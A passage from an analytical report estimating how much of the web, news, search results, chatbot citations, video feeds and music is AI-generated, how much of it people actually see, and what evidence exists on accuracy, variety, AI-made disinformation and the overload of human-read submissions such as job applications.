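Here *s* is AI's share of everything online, *f* is its share of newly published pages, and *r* is the number of pages published in a year divided by the number already there. The left-hand side is the speed at which *s* rises. New pages move *s* towards *f*, and *s* changes more slowly as the two get closer. The equation can leave out deletions as long as site owners remove AI and human pages at the same rate. If *f* stays at 50 per cent and *r* is constant, *s* rises fastest at the start, and its growth falls towards zero as it approaches 50 per cent.

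The rise from 4.6 to 8.1 points a year does not contradict this on its own, because the flow was still climbing during the earlier period. A fairer test is to work out *r* from the earlier period and see whether it predicts the later one. Graphite's articles are all in English, so the right comparison is with English-only pages:

| | February 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
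| Average AI share of new articles (*f*) | 34% | 50% |
| Average AI share of all pages (*s*) | 9% | 24% |
| Gap (*f* − *s*) | 25 points | 26 points |
| Predicted growth per year, with *r* = 0.27 | 6.7 points (used to set *r*) | 7.0 points |
| Estimated growth per year | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

(The values of *s* work backwards from 32.8 per cent using the web study's growth rates. The first value of *f* is a rough average of Graphite's rising series, and the second assumes that the plateau lasted until August.)

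Growth should have stayed about the same, but it was 50% higher than predicted. It should also have slowed during the second period, because the gap between flow and stock shrank from about 34 points in January 2025 to 17 in August 2026. By the end, English pages should have been gaining AI text only half as fast as at the start.

Pew's counts show no sign of slowing either. The flagged share of .com pages rose by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025, and by 2.7 points in the next six months. Pew applied no statistical model, so the acceleration is not just a product of the other team's model. But both studies use Open Pangram, and if that detector has started to raise more false alarms, both would overstate the growth.

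One explanation is that the two studies cover different types of page. Graphite counts articles and list-style posts, while the web study also includes product descriptions, service pages and company profiles. He and Govindan found that many mostly machine-written sites belong to businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. If AI's share of those pages kept rising after its share of articles levelled off, the true *f* is above 50 per cent. *f* would need to average about 64 per cent to produce the observed growth.

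Faster turnover could also explain the numbers. They fit with *f* still at 50 if new pages each year now equal 42 per cent of the stock rather than 27 per cent. Bing's search results offer some evidence of faster publishing. Among established sites there, the typical mostly machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many. But turnover is unlikely to be the full explanation, because if only AI-heavy sites publish faster, AI's share of new pages should rise too, and Graphite found no such rise among articles.

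A third possibility is editing. The equation treats pages as fixed once they are online, but a shop owner who rewrites an old page with a chatbot adds to AI's share of the stock without publishing anything new. The two studies also treat light editing differently, as the web study includes AI-edited pages, while Graphite counts only those where AI accounts for most of the text. He and Govindan looked at 34,172 sites with dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT and found a marked shift towards machine-like text on 14 per cent of them, but this result does not separate rewritten pages from new ones.

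Page types and editing are the most plausible explanations, because both follow from what the two studies counted. Nobody has yet used the same detector to measure AI's share of both existing and new pages of the same kinds. Until someone does, it is safer to conclude that AI's share of the web is rising than that the rise is speeding up.

### Newspapers and other media

Newspapers published far less AI text than the web as a whole. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, a little over half as fully AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

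Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which sells the detector, so an outside check is useful. They compared its results on 1,000 articles with those of GPTZero, a competitor. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4 per cent of the articles that Pangram labelled human but to only 78.4 per cent of those it labelled AI. At those rates, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6 per cent of the whole collection, almost the same total as Pangram, even though the two would disagree about many individual articles. That is a good reason to trust the detectors more on a large sample than on a single article.

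The rate varied widely around the average. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. It flagged about 28 per cent of weather reports but 4 per cent of coverage of war and conflict. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces and 0.7 per cent of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guest writers. The rate was 31 per cent for articles in languages other than English and 8 per cent for those in English, the reverse of the pattern on the wider web. Most of the flagged non-English articles were Spanish-language reporting in the United States, and Russell and colleagues suggest that local bilingual outlets rely more on translation and other automation.

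*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram labelled 188 of 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026 as AI. The researchers gathered those articles to compare detectors, not to estimate how common AI text is in newspapers, so the figure doesn't show that AI's share of the news had doubled in a year.

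The evidence is thinner for other parts of the internet. Research on new Wikipedia articles gives only a minimum for the share made with AI, because it limited false alarms but did not correct for AI text that went undetected. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login or inside an app, so it misses most of LinkedIn and much of social media. Smaller studies reviewed by He and Govindan found that AI text grew sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit, so a figure for one platform is a poor guide to others.

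There are no comparable random samples of images, video or music. Dolezal and colleagues, who measured only text, call for web-scale studies of other media. For now, the available numbers are counts from single platforms, such as Kapwing's for YouTube. Music services can count their own uploads, but a high share of AI tracks at one service might only mean that its rivals had stopped accepting them.

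## How much AI content people actually see

To find out how much AI content people see, researchers have to weight each item by its audience, because a count of pages treats a page with a million readers the same as a page with none. AI's share of what people see can be far above or below its share of what is published.

People have limited time, and ranking software steers most of it towards a few items. In an invented example, a site holds 1,000 articles, half of them AI-made, and gets 100,000 views a month. The 20 top-ranked articles take 80,000 of those views, and the other 980 share the remaining 20,000. If two of the top 20 are AI-made, AI articles get about 18 per cent of all views. If 18 of them are, the figure is about 82 per cent. Half the site's articles are AI-made in both cases, so AI's share of views depends mostly on how many AI articles reach the top.

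### Links as a stand-in for readers

Nobody has visit counts for every page on the web, but researchers can count links. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sorts domains by PageRank, a measure of how central a domain is in the web's network of links. Each domain's score depends on the shares it receives from the domains that link to it, which divide their own scores among all the domains they link to. A link from a widely linked domain therefore counts for more than a link from an obscure one. The score is roughly the share of time that an imaginary surfer clicking links at random would spend on the domain.

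The team divided domains into six tiers. The top tier is tiny and includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The bottom tier, the tail, contains 90 per cent of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. In August 2026, 11.6 per cent of pages in the top tier and 27.5 per cent in the tail contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The gap hardly changed when the team adjusted for language, page length and domain ending.

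The two least central of the six tiers accounted for 78.8 per cent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. They also hold 70.5 per cent of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of the growth even if AI's share had risen equally everywhere. AI's share rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and by 16 points in the other four, so AI text is growing on more central sites too, though more slowly.

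The same data give a rough idea of what the random surfer would meet. Averaged over all the snapshots, the top tier holds 30.2 per cent of PageRank, the second tier 10.1 per cent and the tail 21.3 per cent. The three tiers in between hold the other 38.4 per cent. AI's share is 13.2 per cent in the second tier and rises from each tier to the next. If *m* is the average share in the three in-between tiers, the link-weighted share is:

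(0.302 × 11.6) + (0.101 × 13.2) + (0.384 × *m*) + (0.213 × 27.5) = 10.7 + 0.384*m*

Since *m* must lie between 13.2 and 27.5, AI's link-weighted share is between about 16 and 21 per cent, only modestly lower than the unweighted 23.6 per cent.

Links are a poor guide to what people read, though. Many sites link to the software they run on, but few visitors click those links. The team also scored whole domains, so an organisation's home page counts the same as a page that nobody has opened for years. Real people also search, open apps and go back to the same few sites rather than clicking links at random. If those sites use little AI text, actual exposure could be well below 16 per cent. The audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues suggests this, since the rate of AI use at large papers was less than a fifth of the rate at small ones.

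### Search results

Search results are closer to what people see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector called Surfer classed 14 per cent of the English-language articles and list-style posts in those results as mostly AI-generated and the rest as mostly human-written. Among articles in first place, it classed only 7 per cent as AI-generated.

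The true shares may be lower still. Graphite's own tests found that Surfer wrongly flags 4.2 per cent of human articles and misses 0.6 per cent of AI ones. Correcting for those errors reduces the 14 per cent to about 10, and the 7 per cent to about 3.

Comparing this with Graphite's finding that AI writes about half of new articles overstates how well Google filters out AI text, because search results include articles of every age, and hardly any of those from before 2022 are AI-made. A fairer comparison is with AI's share of all English-only pages, which the growth rates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* imply was about 20 per cent in June 2025. Even that figure is too high for a strict comparison, because it includes pages that people wrote and AI only edited. Google's results may therefore have contained only somewhat less AI text than the web as a whole.

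Age could also help explain why so few AI articles ranked first, since older articles have had longer to attract links. Graphite found that human pages ranked higher than AI pages for the same search term, but this doesn't rule out age as the cause. If age explains much of the difference, AI's share of search results will rise as newer articles replace old ones, even if Google changes nothing.

Graphite is a search-marketing firm, so it has a stake in whether companies think they can get traffic from cheap AI articles without expert help. It did not test AI drafts that people had heavily edited, though it believes these may do better.

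An academic test of Bing found weaker evidence that search engines push AI text down. He, Govindan and colleagues used the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles as search queries between February and August 2025. For 43.8 per cent of the queries, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Because one result is enough for a query to count, these sites could make up as little as 4.4 per cent of top-ten results. Their rank is more informative. Within the top 20, their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing ranked them only slightly lower.

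Both Bing shares are minimums, because the tool misses text from the newest models and could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results. The test also covered only how-to questions, which may attract more mass-produced pages than, say, news searches.

### Chatbots and AI summaries

Graphite also turned some of its search terms into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity. For each chatbot, it classed 82 per cent of the cited articles as human-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), a newer, independent audit, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran Pangram's detector on the cited pages. The detector classed about 16 per cent of the retrievable pages as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT to 27.8 per cent for Copilot, with Perplexity at 9.4 per cent and Gemini at 14.7 per cent.

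The overall figure is probably too low. In a trial on 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-run, the detector missed 31 per cent. If it missed the same proportion of the AI pages that chatbots cited, the true share would be about 23 per cent.

Chatbots may also lead readers to pages that ordinary search would have buried. TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes* describes a comparison in which 40 per cent of the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did not appear in the top 100 ordinary results. AI text is more common on poorly linked sites, so drawing on a wider range of sources could easily expose readers to more of it. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that, on subjects where bad advice can do serious harm,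 AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after they controlled for search rank.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30 per cent of the domains cited in Google's AI summaries did not appear on the first page of search results. Even so, the cited domains were more credible overall than those on that page.

These figures can change greatly depending on how AI content is defined. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* classed only 8.6 per cent of cited pages as purely human and 87.8 per cent as a mixture of human and AI text. By that classification, over 90 per cent of the pages contain AI text. But the mixed group includes pages where the detector attributed as little as 1 per cent of the text to AI, and Graphite would have counted those as human-written.

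All these studies examine the cited pages, which few people open. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier research in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that showed one. Instead, they read the summary, which is itself AI-generated. Xu and colleagues say AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion users, some of whom may not realise that AI wrote the answer. Pew Research Center reports that around half of American adults use chatbots and 24 per cent use them daily. A study of web pages alone would miss these answers, which for many people are probably a larger source of AI text than all the AI-written articles they come across.

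### Video feeds

The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in late 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, in the account's feed. According to Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Content Accounts for Third of YouTube Shorts Feed, Kapwing Research Shows*, 104 of them (21 per cent) were AI-generated. Kapwing classed 165 (33 per cent) as "brainrot", meaning nonsensical, low-quality video, which people can also make without AI. The "third" in the article's title is the brainrot share, not the AI-generated share.

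News reports disagree about what Kapwing counted. PPC Land's *One third of YouTube Shorts feed now consists of AI-generated slop* counts the 104 AI videos separately from the brainrot, which would mean that more than half of the feed was either AI videos or brainrot. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* says that brainrot includes AI slop. Some reports call all 104 videos slop, while others say only that they were AI-generated.

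Kapwing's test measures exposure directly, which none of the web studies do, but only for one account with no viewing history. YouTube had little basis for its recommendations except what is popular with other people. Someone who has watched woodworking videos for five years will see a different feed, possibly with far less AI content, or with far more if they enjoy AI-generated videos. To account for this, Kapwing would need to test many accounts with different histories, rather than check more videos on the same account.

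The test also can't show whether YouTube's software favours AI videos, because Kapwing did not measure their share of uploads. A feed with 21 per cent AI videos shows more of them than were uploaded if they make up 10 per cent of new Shorts, but proportionally fewer if they make up 40 per cent.

Kapwing's survey of popular channels shows that AI videos can find huge audiences. It examined the top 100 channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found that 278 of them, under 2 per cent, published nothing but AI slop. Together these had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that one of them, an Indian channel about an animated monkey, had 2.07 billion views. The 63 billion total is hard to interpret without the views of the other 14,722 channels, and a view of a Short may last only a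 few seconds.

Stat Significant suggests that the 21 per cent figure probably holds for TikTok and Instagram too, because the apps have copied each other's design. This is a guess, since apps that look alike can still differ in their ranking software, payments to creators and users. The figure is even less certain to hold for Facebook, where posts from friends and groups compete with recommended videos.

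### Uploads and listening in music

Music allows a cleaner comparison because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. The French service Deezer said in November 2025 that about 34 per cent of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated, but that these made up only about 0.5 per cent of streams. It judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, with bots playing tracks to collect royalties, so human listeners' exposure was even lower.

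AI-generated music is the clearest known case of a large supply with a tiny audience, but other media may not follow the same pattern. Even popular new songs compete with decades of recorded music, and Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-made out of its recommendations. Short-video feeds rely much more on new material from strangers, and they can show viewers AI videos that the viewers didn't choose.

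### The missing measurement

Stat Significant says that human work still accounts for an outsized share of what people read, but gives no figures. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones, but says it has not checked. Both are probably right about articles, given the evidence from links and search.

Some of the data needed already exist. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) tracks publishers' traffic using a Comscore panel that records the desktop browsing of a large sample of American households. Researchers could run an AI detector on the pages visited in such a panel and weight each page by its visits. They would need to know which articles people opened, not just which sites, because a newspaper's AI-written weather reports may have far fewer readers than its front-page stories. A desktop panel would also miss what people see on their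 phones.

Platforms are in the best position to measure how much AI content people see in their feeds. YouTube could sample 10,000 views at random, instead of 10,000 videos, and check how many were of AI-made videos. A video with a million views would then be a million times as likely to enter the sample as a video with one. Apart from detection errors, the result would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

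## Whether online information has become less accurate

Seeing more AI content leaves people worse off only if it is worse than what they would otherwise have seen. It can be worse in several ways. A page can contain unintentional errors, such as a wrong date or dose. Thousands of accurate pages can repeat the same points in the same tone, which leaves readers with less variety. Someone can also fake a picture or a news report to deceive people.

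Accuracy, variety and deception each need separate evidence. A web full of near-identical articles would lack variety even if every article were accurate. A hoax that ten million people believed would be a serious deception, but it would hardly change the average error rate of the billions of pages online.

### Six beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues, who classed about 35 per cent of new websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, ran the broadest test of errors and variety. They drew 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores dated copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, at most one per site, and kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words. They used Pangram's commercial detector to estimate the AI share for each month, then measured six other properties of the pages.

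Each measure represented a common belief about what AI is doing to the web. The team surveyed about 300 American adults, and a majority agreed with each belief. They then calculated the correlation between each measure and the AI share from month to month. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

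| Belief about the spread of AI content | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Average similarity in meaning between sites | 0.47 | 61% |
| People meet more factual errors | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 75% |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 72% |
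| Articles link less to outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 70% |
| Texts get longer and say less | How far a file-compression program can shrink the text | −0.02 | 61% |
| Personal writing styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences between pages | 0.24 | 83% |

Only the results for similarity and tone were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a strong correlation less than 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who runs six independent tests at that threshold has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Both results would also pass a threshold six times as strict, though, so luck is not a likely explanation. (The survey shares for factual errors add up to 110 per cent. The 75 per cent is probably right, because the total would be 100 if the 20.6 per cent who disagreed were a misprint for 10.6.)

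### How much the result on errors can rule out

The team's method of checking facts was too limited for the second row to prove that AI has not made the web less accurate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or disputed between sources. A month's error rate was the share of its claims that they marked as refuted.

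Fifty checkers each reviewed five pages, for a total of at most 250. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped to test whether checkers agreed, which leaves roughly 200 different pages, or six a month. Each monthly error rate is therefore based on at most about 30 claims. If 5 per cent of claims on the web are false, a typical month's sample would contain one or two false claims, and chance could easily produce none in one month and three in the next.

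The correlation of −0.19 means that errors, if anything, became slightly rarer as AI text spread. With 33 months of data, the 95 per cent interval around it runs from about −0.50 to 0.16. If the true error rate had risen from 5 to 7.5 per cent as AI's share grew, random noise in samples of 30 claims a month would have weakened the expected correlation to about 0.16, so the study can't exclude a rise of that size. If human pages still had an error rate of 5 per cent, AI pages would need a rate of about 12 per cent to cause that rise. The data are therefore compatible with AI pages being more than twice as error-prone as human pages.

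A doubling of the overall error rate is harder to reconcile with the data, because it should have produced a correlation of about 0.3. This conclusion is less certain than it looks, though, because claims on the same page tend to be right or wrong together, which adds noise.

The checkers also took only 41 minutes on average to check up to 25 claims, which is under two minutes per claim for those who had all 25. That is enough time to look up the year a company was founded, but not to assess a medical statistic.

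The study did not count a claim as an error if there was no evidence for or against it. Language models are known for inventing plausible details. If one made up the number of boilers that fail each winter in a small town, a checker would probably find nothing to confirm or refute it. The study may therefore have missed many such errors.

Dolezal and colleagues directly compared AI pages with human pages for similarity and tone, but not for errors. Comparing their error rates directly would have been a better test. The result is reasonable evidence that plain, easily refuted errors did not surge on new English-language websites before mid-2025, but weak evidence that AI pages are as accurate as human ones.

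The test also does not show that three-quarters of Americans were mistaken. The survey asked whether they were personally encountering more errors as AI content became more common, and they may have been thinking of chatbots, videos or social media posts. The test covered only text on new websites, most of which few people visit. People could well be finding more errors in chatbot answers even if new websites are as accurate as before.

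### Less variety and a more cheerful tone

The findings on variety are firmer, but the change is small across the web as a whole. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, pairs of AI sites scored 0.070 on average and pairs of other sites 0.053. The AI figure is about a third higher, but both are close to zero, as one would expect for sites on unrelated subjects. If pairs with one AI site and one other site score halfway between these figures, an increase in the share of AI sites from zero to 35 per cent would raise the overall average only from 0.053 to about 0.059.

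Readers, however, compare pages on one subject rather than random sites, and ten articles about treating a burn could become much more alike without noticeably changing the average similarity across the web. Someone who finds the same advice on ten sites will probably treat it as ten separate opinions. But if all ten site owners asked the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the advice is right, and a mistake by the model could appear on every page.

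The difference in tone is larger, with AI sites averaging a positivity score of 0.70 against 0.34 for the others. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of site that use AI. Many of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found belong to local businesses, which described their services in positive terms long before ChatGPT. The tone measure also used only the first 500 characters of each page, where a business is likely to welcome its customers. Researchers would need to compare AI and human pages of the same type to separate the effect of AI from that of advertising.

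Of the other null results, the one about style is the least conclusive. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, so a fairly strong link is still possible. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style, because they depend on a page's subject and vocabulary as well as its author's voice. The belief that Americans held most often, that distinct writing styles are disappearing, therefore remains largely untested.

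### What fact-checkers count

Random samples of websites are poorly suited to finding deception, because people often spread it through images and videos on social media. The most regular figures come from EDMO, the European network of fact-checkers, which collects them through a monthly questionnaire to its members (EDMO, *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news*, 2026).

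EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reports a record share of fact-checking articles about AI-made or AI-altered falsehoods, and EDMO (2025) reported another record a month later. Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) reports that the share reached 20 per cent in January and March 2026. IDMO's *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026), a monthly report by EDMO's Italian counterpart, gives the latest figure, 18 per cent for October 2026.

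| Oct 2025 | Nov | Dec | Jan 2026 | Feb | Mar | Jun | Jul | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 14% | 16% | 20% | 17% | 20% | 15% | 18% | 15% | 18% |

EDMO also reported falls in April, May and August 2026. The share rose quickly in late 2025 but has not trended upward since January.

The earlier rise in the share of fact-checks about AI fakes, from 12 per cent in October 2025 to 17 per cent in February 2026, came almost entirely from a fall in the total number of fact-checks. EDMO's members published 210 articles about AI fakes in October and 211 in February, while the total fell from 1,722 to 1,253.

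A surge in other falsehoods can also lower AI's share of fact-checks. In August 2026, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, set off a wave of false stories. According to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), immigration accounted for about 22 per cent of that month's fact-checks, and AI's share dropped. Fact-checkers may have seen as many AI fakes as before, but many more misleading claims of other kinds.

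National figures vary a lot. In October 2026, three Italian fact-checking outlets published 133 articles, of which 42 (31.6 per cent) involved AI-generated content. In the United Kingdom, AI fakes make up nearly a quarter of everything the fact-checking charity Full Fact examines, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). Italians may see more AI fakes than the average European, but the Italian figure comes from only three newsrooms, so their editors' choices about what to check could also explain much of the difference.

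None of these figures measures what people see. Fact-checkers leave out nearly all true content, so AI fakes could make up 18 per cent of fact-checks and still be a tiny part of anyone's feed. The figures also count fact-check articles rather than viewers, so a fake that hardly anyone saw counts as much as one that millions watched. A fake that crosses borders can be counted several times, once for each organisation that writes about it.

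EDMO also lists the false stories that circulated most widely, which gives a hint about reach. Of the five for September 2026, one consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another, about Ukrainians forcibly taken to the front, mixed AI fakes with other misleading material. Two out of five is well above AI's 15 per cent share of articles, so AI fakes may be more common among the stories that spread furthest. But five stories is a very small sample, and each story can cover dozens of posts, which makes it more likely that at least one post used AI.

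### What people saw, believed and did

A political fake changes events only if people see it, believe it and then act differently because of it. Most research covers only the first step.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint report with the University of Westminster, goes further by rating the harm that fakes could do. It examines 112 AI-made or AI-altered items, including false statements from chatbots, that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged that 94 of them left people with a substantively false idea. They found a substantive potential for specific harm, such as vigilante violence, financial loss or damage to someone's health, in 46 items and little or none in the other 66. At least 48 items were therefore substantively misleading but unlikely to cause any of the specific harms the analysts considered.

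These ratings cover possible harms rather than recorded ones, and most of the possible harms would also be hard to observe. The analysts thought that 39 outcomes could affect a large part of society or all of it, for example by changing political attitudes, while eight could affect individuals outside any particular group, such as the victims of a scam. It is much harder to establish that a fake video made a country slightly more hostile to climate policy than it is for a bank to confirm that a customer lost money.

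The report opens by claiming that more people in the UK are exposed to AI misinformation than ever before. That is likely, because the technology is new, but a snapshot of 112 examples cannot show it. People saw those examples "tens of millions of times" over 15 months, which is at most one or two views per UK resident.

Most election audits examine only what parties or their supporters published, not how it affected the outcome. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) revisits the group's 2024 study of French parties during the European Parliament and national legislative elections. In those elections, right-wing parties used AI-generated images to amplify anti-EU and anti-immigrant messages, and labelled none of the images. In the 2026 municipal elections, parties increasingly replaced human-made campaign material with AI-generated material, most of it unlabelled.

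AI campaign material isn't always deceptive. A candidate's AI drawing of a sunrise over the town hall misleads no voter about anything important, whereas an invented photograph of migrants attacking a pensioner is a false claim. A count of AI images doesn't distinguish between them. Neither image is evidence of how anyone voted, and Simon and Altay's review of the 2024 elections found no sign of the outsized effects that many people had predicted.

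The Dutch election of October 2025 gives more reason for worry, because a few fakes attracted a lot of attention. It suggests that a low count of AI posts doesn't guarantee low exposure. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory summarises research that found relatively little AI content, but also deepfake posts with 23 times the engagement of standard political content. If one post in every 100 got that much engagement, it would account for about 19 per cent of the total.

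However, the figure of 23 describes only some of the deepfakes, and the most successful human-made posts also do far better than average. People react to posts they find funny or outrageous as well as to posts they believe. The researchers still considered the election fundamentally fair.

A year later, fakes spread widely during unrest in France, where students began protesting in late September 2026 and riots followed in October. IDMO describes AI-made images and videos of looted shops, Paris in flames and elderly people being robbed. Others showed police officers marching in solidarity with the protesters. A picture of the Pink Panther at a demonstration went viral across Europe, probably because somebody wanted to earn money from the attention. It can't have fooled many people, so an AI picture can go viral without deceiving most of its viewers.

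Supporters of foreign governments also spread misleading content. The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026) describes videos that imitated Western news outlets, some with false claims that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent. The article does not establish that AI produced the videos, and an editor with ordinary software could have made something similar.

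i24NEWS's *Russian network, Israeli and MAGA-linked accounts amplified anti-immigration narratives during French unrest* (2026) reports that EU and French officials found no evidence that foreign actors had sparked the protests. This is useful evidence against the idea that an outside power started the unrest with a few videos, but it leaves open whether fakes made some protesters angrier or made people elsewhere in Europe more hostile to immigrants. The second possibility seems more likely to matter, since people in Warsaw, unlike those in Paris, couldn't see for themselves what was happening.

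Fakes of wars and disasters have the same advantage, because most viewers are far away and genuine footage is often scarce in the first hours. Some mislead more than others. Someone fooled by an AI video of the floods in Nepal is still right that Nepal has flooded. EDMO thinks people probably shared such videos for money. Someone who believes an invented video of Ukrainians surrendering to Russian troops may misjudge how the war is going, and an invented video of forced recruitment may make them less willing to support Ukraine. Widespread circulation doesn't show that the videos had either effect.

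Even less is clear about the war between Israel, the United States and Iran. EDMO's members published 17 fact-checks about it in September 2026, just over 1 per cent of their total, and the Italian outlets published three in October. EDMO counts articles by topic and by use of AI separately, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers how many of the falsehoods were made with AI. The counts also cover only two months, which can't represent the whole war. To judge the effect of AI fakes about the war, researchers would need to know how many people saw each one before a correction appeared, how many still believed it afterwards, and whether anyone fled, panicked or changed their view of the war as a result.

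Fraud provides much clearer evidence of harm. In the Hong Kong video-call fraud, all three steps and the amount lost are known. By contrast, a voter who changes their mind about immigration may have seen ten fakes and fifty accurate reports that month, and probably couldn't say which of them changed their mind.

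## What happens when humans must read every submission

An unwanted video in a feed takes up a second or two of each viewer's time, and if most people swipe past it, the platform stops showing it. Magazines don't have a crowd of viewers to filter short story submissions, so an editor has to open each one and read at least a page before rejecting it. The same is true of security flaw reports, papers sent to research archives and job applications. AI has made all of these much easier to write, but a person still needs about as long to read them.

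Open submission channels can break down at volumes that would be negligible on a large platform. In February 2023, about 500 AI-generated stories led a well-known magazine to close submissions.

### How a reading queue fills up

Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories a month and its editor spends five minutes on each, or 83 hours. If people send another 1,000 stories made with AI, the reading time doubles to 167 hours. The editor then installs a filter that stops 90 per cent of the AI stories and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the human ones. That leaves 980 human stories and 100 AI stories, which take 90 hours to read. The editor recovers nearly all the lost time, but 20 human authors are rejected without anyone reading their work.

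The editor could rescue most of those authors' stories by glancing at all 920 rejected ones, which would add about 15 hours at a minute each. But if the number of machine-made stories grows tenfold, 1,000 of them get past the filter. Reading then takes 165 hours again, and glancing at the rejected stories takes another 150. All these figures are invented, but a filter with a fixed error rate gives only temporary relief if the supply of machine-made stories keeps growing.

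### Tailored letters and the loss of a signal

Visible effort in a submission, as in a long, careful article online, is now weaker evidence, or what economists call a signal, that its author is serious. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, an action reveals ability when able people find it easier than others do, so that only they think it worth doing. For example, a programmer who understands a job posting can quickly write three specific sentences about it, while someone who doesn't will probably paste in a standard letter.

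In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people bid for short jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the application letters on nine questions, with double weight for the five about how well the letter fitted the job. A letter that was almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for fit. To measure effort, they recorded the time between each worker opening the posting and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

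Before ChatGPT, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less. Workers who spent longer on a letter scored higher and were more likely to complete the job successfully. In the months from late March 2024, the same improvement helped only as much as asking for about $15 less, and a high score no longer predicted successful completion. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, workers had spent less time on the ones that scored higher.

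Employers seem to have turned to reputation instead. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth $28 before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards. That score depends mostly on past work on the site, which newcomers don't have. The average job also drew 63 applications, up from 29, but the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which workers choose a price and a level of effort, more able workers find effort easier, and employers infer ability from what they see. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, partly because they could no longer tell them apart.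 More able workers also tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when price mattered more. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, because employers' savings on wages made up for the lower ability of the workers they hired.

The evidence that the signal weakened is strong because it comes from what employers did. The 19 per cent figure is less certain because it describes a market in which letters give no information about applicants, whereas employers in 2024 still placed some value on tailored letters. In the real data, the hiring rate fell by about 3 per cent after ChatGPT and the completion rate by about 1 per cent, which doesn't look like a collapse. However, AI may have hidden some of the damage by helping weaker programmers finish their jobs.

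### Clarkesworld

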